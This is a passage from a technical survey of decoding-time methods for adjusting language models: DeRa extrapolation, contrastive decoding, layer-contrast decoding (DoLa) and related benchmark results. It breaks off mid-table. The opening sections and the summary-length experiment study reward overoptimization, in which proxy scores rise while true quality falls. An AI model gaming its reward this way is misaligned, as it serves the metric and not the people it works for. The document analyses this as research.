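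DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length during training didn't remove the decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a written checklist. On a medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

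How far one can safely go depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for this. In their simplified setting, the quality of answers follows a bell curve. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so the most it can do is help pick out the best of those. The best of N random draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log N. A KL budget of K imposes its own limit, which grows with the square root of K. The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

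√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more true improvement and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only about 2.3 nats (the natural-log unit of KL divergence).

To test the prediction about M, Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They optimized against the proxies by best-of-n sampling and by exponential reweighting, the operation in the DeRa identity. Under both methods, the highest gold score grew with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The result suggests that a pair of models trained on a small preference dataset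 leaves little room to extrapolate beyond λ = 1, and that collecting more data increases that room slowly.

Besides rising and then falling, true quality can improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, according to Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They prove that it changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. This is a useful rule of thumb for a search over λ, but it needs a further assumption about how true quality varies with the proxy score. Without that assumption, quality could rise, fall and rise again as λ increases. This would happen if four answers, alternately bad and good, dominated in turn because each had a higher learned reward than the last but was much rarer under the SFT model.

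### Working one token at a time

The exact formula requires a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. DeRa therefore applies the same reweighting to each token separately:

next-token probabilities = softmax(λ × aligned logits + (1 − λ) × SFT logits)

DeRa applies the general extrapolation formula to next-token logits, so it doesn't account for how the models differ at later tokens. Suppose an answer can open in two ways, and both models give each opening 50%. After opening 1, the models agree on everything that follows. After opening 2, the SFT model gives each of two continuations 50%, while the aligned model gives one 90% and the other 10%. At λ = 2, the exact formula gives opening 2 a probability of 62%, because it leads to the answer whose probability increased most in training. DeRa leaves it at 50%, because the two models don't differ at the first token.

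The exact probability of a token includes a factor that DeRa leaves out: the average of (A/S)^λ over all the continuations the SFT model might write after that token. This factor equals 1 for every token when λ is 0 or 1, so DeRa reproduces the two original models exactly at those values. Beyond λ = 1, the factor keeps growing wherever the models disagree about the continuation, so the approximation tends to get worse with further extrapolation.

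### What happened beyond λ = 1

Liu and colleagues began with a reward they knew was flawed. They trained a small T5 model to summarise news articles and rewarded it only for producing summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long. A model can earn the full reward by copying the start of the article and stopping at the right length. DeRa earned about as much reward as models retrained with the corresponding penalties, and its summaries had similar lengths. But as the length reward rose, another language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries to be worse.

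For a more realistic test, they trained a larger T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model based on human preferences and a penalty of β = 0.1. They tried λ = 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to penalties of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and also retrained a model at each penalty. They used PaLM 2 to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. Some values of λ above 1 gave better summaries than the original model, and the retrained models confirmed that the original penalty had been too strong. When they trained the summariser with DPO instead, the best λ was below 1, so even two models for the same task can need adjusting in opposite directions.

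Liu and colleagues report that DeRa and the retrained models agreed well even above λ = 1, which is true of the win rates. In their appendix, they also measured how often each model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. On this measure, however, the gap between DeRa and the retrained models widened as λ rose, and they acknowledge that DeRa stops being a good approximation in this range. DeRa is therefore more reliable for finding a promising penalty to retrain with than for replacing the retrained model.

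Two of their demonstrations are closer to what people usually mean by alignment. In one, a PaLM 2 model had to turn a list of arguments for and against a policy into prose without adding any claims. In the student debt example, the model invented an argument when λ was close to 0. At λ = 2 it wrote a clean paragraph with no additions. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. Copying is this task's equivalent of the padded answer, because a model that only copies can't add a false claim. Liu and colleagues trained this stage on just 60 examples and present the outcome as an illustration, without error rates.

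The other demonstration used the chat model Zephyr-7b and a request for help making a fake credit card. The SFT model gave instructions, and the preference-trained model advised against it. At λ = 10 the model still refused, but its words ran together and its sentences became incoherent. Extrapolation did not make the refusal more useful, because the model was already refusing at λ = 1.

Zephyr's general chat quality had little room to improve either. Liu and colleagues tested values of λ from 0 to 2 on MT-Bench, and the score was already close to its best at λ = 1. This fits ExPO's very small MT-Bench gain on the same model. Interpolation was at least as useful as extrapolation. When Liu and colleagues retrained Zephyr with twice the penalty, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, its MT-Bench score dropped only from 7.37 to 7.23 and it kept more of its skill in mathematics. They also tried combining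 the two models' weights instead of their logits, which avoids running two models but performed worse.

### A variance condition for image models

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, adapted the method to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts a bell curve of possible next images, with a mean and a variance. Reweighting two bell curves gives another bell curve, whose variance satisfies

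1/σ²_new = (1 − λ)/σ²_ref + λ/σ²_aligned

Here "ref" marks the original model and "aligned" the preference-trained one. Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, both terms are at least zero and their sum is positive, so the result is a valid variance. Above 1, the original model's term becomes negative. The formula then works only if

λ/σ²_aligned > (λ − 1)/σ²_ref

At λ = 2, for example, the aligned model's variance must be less than twice the original's, and at λ = 5 less than 1.25 times. Manujith and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to λ between 0 and 1. But the condition only matters if the variances differ. If they are equal, as in the standard setup the paper describes, the new variance is the same at every λ and only the mean moves. Failures in that setup must come from moving the mean too far or from approximating step by step.

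In their experiments, the imitation did become less accurate when λ was above 1. They aligned the image generator Stable Diffusion XL at six penalties and used the model with β = 2,000 to imitate the other five. (Penalties for image models are on a different scale from those for language models.) They scored the images with PickScore, a model that predicts which image people will prefer. For stronger penalties, where λ is below 1, the imitation's score was within 0.14% of the real model's. The error was 0.78% at λ = 2 and 1.35% at λ = 4.

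All six real models scored between 0.2273 and 0.2314, a range so narrow that the small error at λ = 4 is about three-quarters of it. At λ = 2, retraining with the weaker penalty barely changed the starting model's score, from 0.2313 to 0.2314, but extrapolation lowered it to 0.2296. In this case extrapolation overshot earlier than real training did, so a developer relying on it would have wrongly rejected the weaker penalty.

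The method worked better in the other direction. A model trained with a very weak penalty of β = 250 produced images with distorted colour and contrast, a sign that it was exploiting the reward. Interpolating it back towards the original model reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance between its images and those of a model without this problem from 73.0 to 50.7. This metric compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means they are more similar.

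### Building the control into one model

DeRa has to run two complete models. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, put both into one network. They copied the SFT model's first layer, initialized the copy to pass its input through unchanged, and inserted it before the original layers. They then trained only this new layer with DPO, which was 2% of the parameters for Llama 3.1 8B. To generate text, the network processes the prompt both with and without the new layer and combines the two sets of logits using λ. A user can therefore change λ from one message to the next. The network still processes each token along both paths, but it stores only one set of the original weights.

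They tested four models with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The benchmarks included Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and the second turn of MT-Bench, which is a follow-up question. Each cell gives the scores at λ = 1, 1.5 and 2.

| Model | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0 / 17.3 / 21.8 | 11.53 / 12.71 / 12.01 | 6.36 / 6.74 / 6.24 |
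| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4 / 29.8 / 34.3 | 20.45 / 21.99 / 20.90 | 7.13 / 7.31 / 7.04 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8 / 16.3 / 15.3 | 9.13 / 8.64 / 7.15 | 6.59 / 6.54 / 6.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 / 50.8 / 50.3 | 25.74 / 30.69 / 30.99 | 6.70 / 5.94 / 5.58 |

Going from λ = 1 to λ = 2 raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 6.6 points on average, but it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval rate by only about one point. Longer answers probably account for part of the difference. In three of the four models, the raw AlpacaEval rate rose more than the length-controlled rate, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where both fell, the raw rate fell less. Most of the length-controlled scores were higher at λ = 1.5 than at λ = 2.

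The two larger models were also tested on knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 60.7% to 54.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 72.7% to 65.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. TruthfulQA scores rose from 56.9% to 61.1% for Llama and from 58.4% to 61.1% for Qwen. General knowledge scores hardly changed. ExPO also raised TruthfulQA scores and lowered mathematics scores.

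Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall in Qwen2.5 7B's second-turn score to the preference dataset, UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn conversations. In one example, the user gives the model a puzzle about coloured cars in a row of parking spaces, then asks it to list the colours from last to first. The model gives a general ranking of popular car colours instead of using the puzzle. Lowering λ for the follow-up fixed most of the problem. With λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second, the second-turn score rose from 5.58 to 7.71.

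The training data can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary DPO on the same dataset raised Qwen2.5 7B's second-turn score from 7.01 to 7.80. A follow-up paper, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), compared the one-layer method with DeRa. In both cases, extrapolating to λ = 2 continued the change that training had started. DeRa raised the score further, to 8.28. Training with the one-layer method had already lowered the score from 7.01 to 6.70, and extrapolation lowered it again.

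In the same comparison, the effect of DeRa depended on the model. At λ = 2, DeRa raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, and both models improved on both turns of MT-Bench. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the Arena-Hard rate fell from 15.6% to 9.9%. Llama 3.2 3B gained 8.2 points on Arena-Hard but lost more than a point on the second turn of MT-Bench. The paper lists identical AlpacaEval scores for the two smaller models with DeRa, which looks like a copying error, so the other benchmarks are more reliable evidence.

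## Contrasting a large language model with a small one

In the pairs discussed so far, the stronger model was the weaker one after further training. Contrastive decoding usually pairs two models of different sizes from the same family. In the original experiments, neither model had been through preference training, so they differed mostly in capability.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) developed the method for open-ended writing. A model that always picks the most likely continuation soon repeats itself, while one that samples from its probabilities tends to drift off topic. Small models have these faults more often than large ones. The method therefore runs a small model, the "amateur", alongside a large one, the "expert", and favours tokens that are much more probable under the expert than under the amateur.

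### The score and the mask

Their score for each possible next token is

log(expert probability) − log(amateur probability)

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an adjustable version:

(1 + β) × expert logit − β × amateur logit

This equals the expert's logit plus β times the difference between the two models' logits, so β is the same as α in the general extrapolation formula. As α grows, the expert's own ranking matters less. In the limit, only the difference counts, as in the original score of Li and colleagues.

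Such an extreme step needs a safeguard. In one of the paper's examples, the expert gave the junk token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the amateur's probability was almost 40,000 times lower, so it got the highest score. The opposite error happens with easy tokens. After "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 99%, so the correct ending scores almost zero.

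Li and colleagues deal with both errors using a plausibility mask, which drops every token whose probability under the expert is less than a tenth of the top token's. This removes "NetMessage", and when the expert is nearly certain, the mask leaves only one candidate, so the contrast can't change the choice. Without the mask, the method stopped producing usable language. Its MAUVE score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated texts resemble human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

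### What improved

With the mask in place, human raters preferred the contrastive text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the most likely tokens. For fluency the ratio was 1.4. The experts were GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and OPT-13B, and the amateurs were the smallest models in the same families. Quality was best when the gap in size was largest, and using the larger model as the amateur made the text worse. An extremely weak amateur didn't work well either. MAUVE fell to 0.73 with a model that predicts each word from only the two before it, probably because its mistakes are too unlike the expert's.

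O'Brien and Lewis tested reasoning with the first LLaMA models, which are now outdated. Their amateur had 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems when the models wrote out their reasoning before each answer.

| α | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 17.0% | 35.2% | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | 11.5% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 57.7% |
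| 0.5 | 13.6% | 22.9% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 44.6% |

The 65B model's best result was slightly above GPT-3.5's 57.1% and required about 3% more computation. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.0% at α = 1, but its GSM8K score fell well below the baseline at the same α. The best α therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

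Extrapolating from preference training tended to lower GSM8K scores, but contrasting a large model with a small one raises them, presumably because the larger model's advantage includes the ability to reason in steps. The gain doesn't extend to every skill. At α = 0.5, the 65B model's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 58.4% to 57.6% on bare multiplication and subtraction. O'Brien and Lewis read 100 GSM8K answers and found that the contrast reduced misunderstandings from 24 to 21 and skipped steps from 22 to 20, but doubled arithmetic errors from four to eight. These counts are too small to be conclusive, though they fit the other results.

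The contrast also didn't help on MATH, a much harder set of problems, where the 65B model's score went from 10.6% to 10.3%. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that these problems were far too hard for the expert model. If neither model can solve a problem, the difference between them is of little help.

The amateur can also be a partly trained model or an early layer of the expert. Using a fully trained 7B model as the amateur lowered the 65B model's GSM8K score to 49.9%, but using a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through that 7B model's training raised it to 57.0%.

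### A hypothetical larger model

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why subtracting a small model's logits from a large model's can improve the large model. It proves that, under certain conditions, the result imitates a model larger than either.

They write the contrastive logit as

expert logit − (amateur logit)/T

where T is the amateur's temperature, a number that divides its logits and makes its probabilities more even when it is above 1. Rearranging this gives

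(1 − 1/T) × [expert logit + (expert logit − amateur logit)/(T − 1)]

The bracketed expression is the extrapolation formula with α = 1/(T − 1). The factor in front of it makes the final probabilities more even but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

Now suppose that every token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. Going α times the difference past the expert in logits then corresponds to going α times as far past it in log size. The result has the logits of a model of size

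expert size × (expert size/amateur size)^α

Take an expert with 6.9 billion parameters and an amateur with 70 million, which is a ratio of about 99:

| Amateur temperature T | α | Size of the imitated model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 22 billion |
| 3 | 0.5 | 69 billion |
| 2 | 1 | 680 billion |
| 1.5 | 2 | 67 trillion |

As T approaches 1, the size grows without limit. The theorem requires T to be above 1, so it doesn't cover the main experiments of Li and colleagues, who set T to 1 for OPT and 0.5 for GPT-2.

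The sizes in the table depend entirely on the straight-line assumption, and the GSM8K results show how badly it can fail. For the 65B expert and the 1.5B amateur, the formula gives 167 billion parameters at α = 0.25, 428 billion at α = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at α = 1. A real model of 2.8 trillion parameters, trained in the same way, should do at least as well as the 65B model, but the contrast at α = 1 scored more than six points lower. The prediction is plausible for a short step but wrong for a long one, much like the straight-line argument for extrapolating weights.

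The theorem helps explain why a large gap in size works well. At the same temperature, a smaller amateur implies a larger imitated model, and two distant points usually determine a line better than two close ones. But the theorem doesn't fully explain the choice of amateur. By the formula, a 7B amateur at α = 0.5 should make the 65B expert imitate a model of about 200 billion parameters, yet in practice it lowered the score.

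It also shows why the two models should share their training data. Otherwise, extrapolating along the line between them amplifies differences between the datasets as well as the effect of size. Chang and colleagues point out that if the amateur's data made it much more likely than the expert to mention Biden rather than Trump, the contrast would push towards Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2020 to 2024.

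### Obvious blindness

Even with shared data, the contrast can reject an answer because it is too easy, which Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, a question's clues point to bees. Both models give "bees" a high score, but only the expert gives a substantial score to less common answers such as "invertebrates". Because the score for "invertebrates" rises steeply between the two models, extrapolation can rank it first, although it is a worse answer because many invertebrates can't fly.

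Some invented logits show how this happens:

| Answer | Amateur | Expert | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Invertebrates | 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The expert's logit for "bees" is two higher than its logit for "invertebrates", which gives odds of about 7 to 1. "Bees" still scores higher at α = 0.5, but "invertebrates" scores higher at α = 1. The mask doesn't prevent this, because "invertebrates" has more than a tenth of the probability of "bees" under the expert. A stricter mask would remove "invertebrates", but it would also remove many good alternatives elsewhere and make the text less varied.

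In a real family of models, the score for "invertebrates" would probably level off as size increased. Two models can't reveal this, because a straight line fits any two points. Chang and colleagues therefore add models of intermediate size and fit a curve to each token's probability:

p(s) = p∞ + a × exp(−b(s − d))

Here s is the logarithm of model size, and a, b and d control the curve's height, steepness and starting point. As s increases, the probability approaches p∞, the estimate for an infinitely large model. For tokens whose probability rises with size, the method fits the curve to 1 − p. Working with probabilities instead of logits also prevents a tiny amateur probability from producing an enormous score.

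Running a whole family of models for every token would take too much compute, so Chang and colleagues fine-tune the amateur on a small part of Wikipedia to make the usual contrastive formula yield the probabilities the curves predict. They call the method asymptotic probability decoding. Generating text then takes no more compute than ordinary contrastive decoding.

They tested it on the Pythia family, with a 6.9B expert. The measure below is the perplexity of the correct answer, so lower is better. QASC is a set of science questions, which they asked both with and without the relevant facts in the prompt.

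| Method | CommonsenseQA | QASC, question only | QASC with facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 8.38 | 8.13 | 5.70 |
| Contrastive decoding | 6.18 | 7.74 | 5.69 |
| Asymptotic probability decoding | 5.88 | 7.77 | 5.02 |
| Pythia 12B | 8.14 | 7.61 | 4.78 |

Supplying the facts makes the QASC questions easier. Ordinary contrastive decoding then gives almost no benefit, but the repaired version still helps. This would be expected if the ordinary method penalizes obvious answers.

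The repair is less convincing elsewhere. With OPT models, ordinary contrastive decoding did slightly better than the repair on CommonsenseQA, and the results with Qwen1.5 were mixed. When OPT continued passages from Wikipedia, the repair reduced the share of names that didn't appear in the relevant articles from 36.0% to 32.3%, but severe repetition rose from 2.5% to 5.2%. A version that used only the smallest and largest Pythia models also beat ordinary contrastive decoding in this kind of test, so part of the improvement comes from using a curve that levels off rather than from the intermediate models. Chang and colleagues are unsure whether such curves would fit models trained with SFT or RLHF.

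### Does the contrast itself help?

The mask changes the output even without an amateur, because it stops the model from sampling unlikely tokens. An improvement over ordinary sampling may therefore have little to do with the contrast. Researchers have examined this closely in models that take both images and text, where contrastive decoding is often used to prevent descriptions of objects that aren't in the picture. Here the amateur is the same model with a degraded input. One method adds noise to the image, another adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and a third keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention.

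Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, compared such methods with the mask alone and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. They had three models describe 500 photographs and counted the captions that mentioned at least one absent object:

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
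|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Noisy-image contrast with mask | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Low-attention contrast with mask | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Mask alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The mask alone did better than the contrast in five of the six comparisons, and greedy decoding was best for every model. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the gains in captioning come from the mask, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. When they replaced the noisy-image contrast in LLaVA with random numbers of similar average and spread, the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 57.2% to 51.4%.

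They found a different problem on 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture. Greedy decoding got 85.5% right and the best contrastive method got 85.9%. Adding a fixed number to every "yes" score, an adjustment that uses no information about the image, got 86.9%. They chose that number on the same questions, which favours it somewhat. Even so, a method that only makes a model more likely to say yes can appear to improve the model's perception.

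*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that excludes both effects. Each of 2,000 pictures comes with five possible objects, only one of which is present. Chen and colleagues read the logits from both versions of the model before applying any mask, then check whether the contrast raises the present object's score more than it raises the scores of the four absent objects on average. A shift that raises every score equally cancels out.

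The four methods differed widely on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The fourth uses an amateur that keeps only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention.

| Contrast | Pushes the right way | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Noisy image | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Low-attention image parts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
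| High-attention image parts | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The two methods whose difference almost always pointed the right way improved further at α = 3, while the other two got worse. At α = 1, the low-attention method corrected 288 answers but spoiled 81 that had been right, while the misleading instruction corrected 135 and spoiled eight. The misleading instruction made a small but dependable change, so it could be extrapolated further. The average improvement is therefore a poor guide on its own to how far one can extrapolate, because how often the difference points the wrong way also matters.

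A good result with one model doesn't guarantee the same with another. With InstructBLIP-Vicuna 13B, the misleading instruction shifted the model in the right direction on only 5.6% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

Bendre and colleagues found almost no useful signal in the contrast, while Chen and colleagues found a strong one for some methods. Their results may differ because they used different tasks. A contrast that helps a model choose between five named objects can still fail to improve a long caption, where it also alters every other word. Both teams agree that the noisy-image contrast doesn't work on LLaVA 7B.

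These findings apply only partly to text-only models, where the amateur is usually a separate, smaller network. The mask can't explain the GSM8K gains in the earlier table, because O'Brien and Lewis used greedy decoding with and without the contrast. The mask alone doesn't change greedy decoding, because it always keeps the most likely token. They also found no benefit from the mask alone when they sampled many solutions and took the most common answer. With 20 samples, the full method raised the 65B model's accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%.

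The human ratings Li and colleagues collected are more open to doubt. Their raters compared contrastive decoding with sampling methods that lacked this mask, so the mask may account for some of the added coherence. But it can't account for the lack of repetition, because moving closer to greedy decoding would have made the text more repetitive. On a scale of variety from 0 to 1, greedy text from OPT-13B scored 0.03 on Wikipedia prompts, and contrastive text scored 0.91.

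### Separating instruction-following from knowledge

Contrastive decoding can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a fully post-trained model as the expert and its pretrained version as the amateur. They reasoned that the two share most of their knowledge, so subtracting the amateur from the expert should leave mainly the ability to follow instructions. Facts to which both models assign high probability get no boost. The method relies on this effect, although it causes errors in question answering.

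Ichinose and colleagues had three such experts answer about 250,000 user requests, using the original contrastive score and the mask. They trained three pretrained student models, with four to eight billion parameters, on these answers and compared them with students trained on the experts' ordinary answers. Averaged over the nine teacher-student pairs, training on the contrastive answers raised the score on WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, from 45.3 to 48.9. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 56.2% to 61.3%, and the length-controlled rate rose from 42.1% to 45.5%. Only five of the nine students improved on MT-Bench.

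A separate judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the contrastive answers about as highly as the ordinary ones. The contrastive answers seem to have helped because they showed more clearly what the students needed to learn, not because they were better answers.

This success is surprising given the results of extrapolating weights. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated weights from a pretrained model through its SFT version, the model usually didn't improve and sometimes collapsed. Ichinose and colleagues amplified a similar difference much more aggressively and still got answers of normal quality. The mask probably made this possible, because it limits every choice to tokens that are already plausible under the finished model, while weight extrapolation has no such limit.

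The two kinds of difference are nevertheless related. If later training changes the weights only slightly, the contrastive score of a token is approximately

(change in weights) · (gradient of the token's log-probability)

The gradient lists how strongly each weight affects the token's log-probability, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. The score is highest for tokens whose probability the change in weights raises most. Training on these tokens should therefore move a student's weights in a similar direction, even if the student has a different architecture and its weights can't be subtracted from the teacher's.

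Ichinose and colleagues tested this on Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. They trained the pretrained checkpoint on each kind of answer and compared the resulting weight change with the one from the model's real training, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Ordinary answers gave 0.132 and contrastive answers 0.149. The contrastive answers brought the weight change closer to the real one, but most of it still went in other directions.

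Ichinose and colleagues found almost identical similarities whether they measured them against the change from SFT alone or against the change from all the later stages, including reinforcement learning. SFT may account for most of the total change in weights, which would explain this result. If so, the difference between a pretrained and a finished model consists largely of what SFT teaches, such as answering in the expected form and attending to the request.

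The benchmark scores fit this account, but they don't show that knowledge cancels out, because judges also reward style and detail. They are also weak evidence about values. Refusals and other safety behaviour learned after pretraining are part of the same difference, so the contrast should amplify them too. However, Ichinose and colleagues did not consider whether the answers were harmful.

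## Contrasting late and early layers of one model

Contrastive decoding usually needs a second, smaller model. *DoLa* (Decoding by Contrasting Layers; Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the weaker prediction from an early layer of the large model itself. Its purpose is to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that contradict facts the model saw in training.

### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

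A language model represents each token as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the output head converts the list into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so the numbers change gradually and the head can also convert the list from an earlier layer. Applying the head after layer 16 of 32 gives a complete set of next-token probabilities. *LayerSkip* (2024) points out that this is equivalent to skipping the remaining layers.

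Chuang and colleagues illustrate their idea with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, presumably because it is a grammatically plausible answer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later layers. Subtracting an early layer's prediction from the last layer's therefore favours "Olympia".

At each token, DoLa compares the last layer's probabilities with those from a range of earlier layers, such as the upper half of the network. It picks the early layer that differs most from the last one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. Each token's score is then

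log(last layer's probability) − log(early layer's probability)

DoLa treats the last layer as the stronger model and the early layer as the weaker one. It uses the original contrastive score, so it needs the same plausibility mask. It also applies a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Generating text takes 1% to 8% longer than usual.

Chuang and colleagues choose the most different layer because the model is likely to add factual knowledge after it. When LLaMA 7B predicted names and dates, its probabilities kept changing in the last layers, but for words such as "was" and "the" they settled by the middle layers. In a set of texts with labelled names, the most different layer was between layers 20 and 30 for 59% of the tokens in names and 22% of other tokens.

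### Why an early layer is not an early stage of training

An earlier checkpoint is a complete model, and its difference from a later checkpoint reflects what training changed. The difference between two layers reflects what the later layers compute for one token. Training adjusts all the layers together, so layer 16 of a finished model has had as much training as layer 32. Ordinary training doesn't require layer 16 to predict the next token, only to pass something useful to layer 17. In *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026), stopping one layer early made predictions significantly worse unless the model had been trained with layers randomly left out.

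*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du et al., 2026) compared each layer of Pythia-12B with the model's final output at successive training checkpoints. Early in training, similarity to the output rose steadily with depth. By the end, the middle layers had become less similar to the output, and most of the convergence happened near the final layer. In a small Qwen3 model, instruction tuning shifted convergence to even later layers. An intermediate prediction from a modern model is therefore more like an unfinished calculation than a less trained model's answer.

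This matters for alignment because the difference between layers doesn't isolate the effect of preference training or any other training stage. If a model's tendency to refuse a harmful request is already strong in the middle layers, subtracting the output of one of those layers gives the refusal little extra weight.

### Results on the LLaMA models of 2023

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the first LLaMA models, which had no instruction tuning. For the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, they used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models to rate whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. They prompted the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. That reply counts as true but uninformative.

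| Model | True | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 34.8% → 49.2% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

Chuang and colleagues say that DoLa consistently raises truthfulness, but the 33B model's score fell because it declined to answer far fewer questions. A fairer comparison excludes replies of "I have no comment". Among the remaining answers, the share that were true rose by 13 to 14 points in all four models (from 39% to 53% in the 33B model).

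The gains were smaller on other tasks. In FACTOR, a model picks the one accurate continuation of a passage from four options. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | FACTOR (Wikipedia) | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 58.6% → 62.2% | 60.1% → 64.1% | 10.8% → 10.5% |
| LLaMA 13B | 62.6% → 66.2% | 66.6% → 67.6% | 16.7% → 18.0% |
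| LLaMA 33B | 69.5% → 70.3% | 69.9% → 72.1% | 33.8% → 35.5% |
| LLaMA 65B | 72.2% → 72.4% | 70.5% → 72.9% | 51.2% → 54.0% |

Results in the appendix only partly support the explanation that DoLa works by finding the layers where facts emerge. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, LLaMA 7B ranked the best answer first on 25.6% of questions with ordinary decoding and 32.2% with DoLa. Subtracting the prediction from layer 0, before any of the main layers had run, gave 31.6%. Layer 0 has access only to the current token, so it can predict little more than which word usually comes next. Most of the gain doesn't depend on finding a particular layer. The choice of layer matters more on FACTOR, where picking layers at random lowered the 13B model's Wikipedia score from 62.6% to 54.8%.

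The largest multiple-choice gain also depends on how answers are scored. MC2, which measures how much probability goes to true answers, rose from 40.6% to 63.8% for the 7B model. It rose only to 52.2%, about half the gain, when Chuang and colleagues converted the contrastive scores back into proper probabilities.

DoLa failed on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model. It lowered the model's score on the news part of FACTOR from 41.0% to 22.2%, which is worse than guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that such a small model stores too few facts for its layers to differ usefully.

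### Newer models

*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on instruction-tuned models from 2024. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but they chose DoLa's range of layers separately for each benchmark, which should have helped DoLa.

| Model | True (TruthfulQA) | Informative (TruthfulQA) | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
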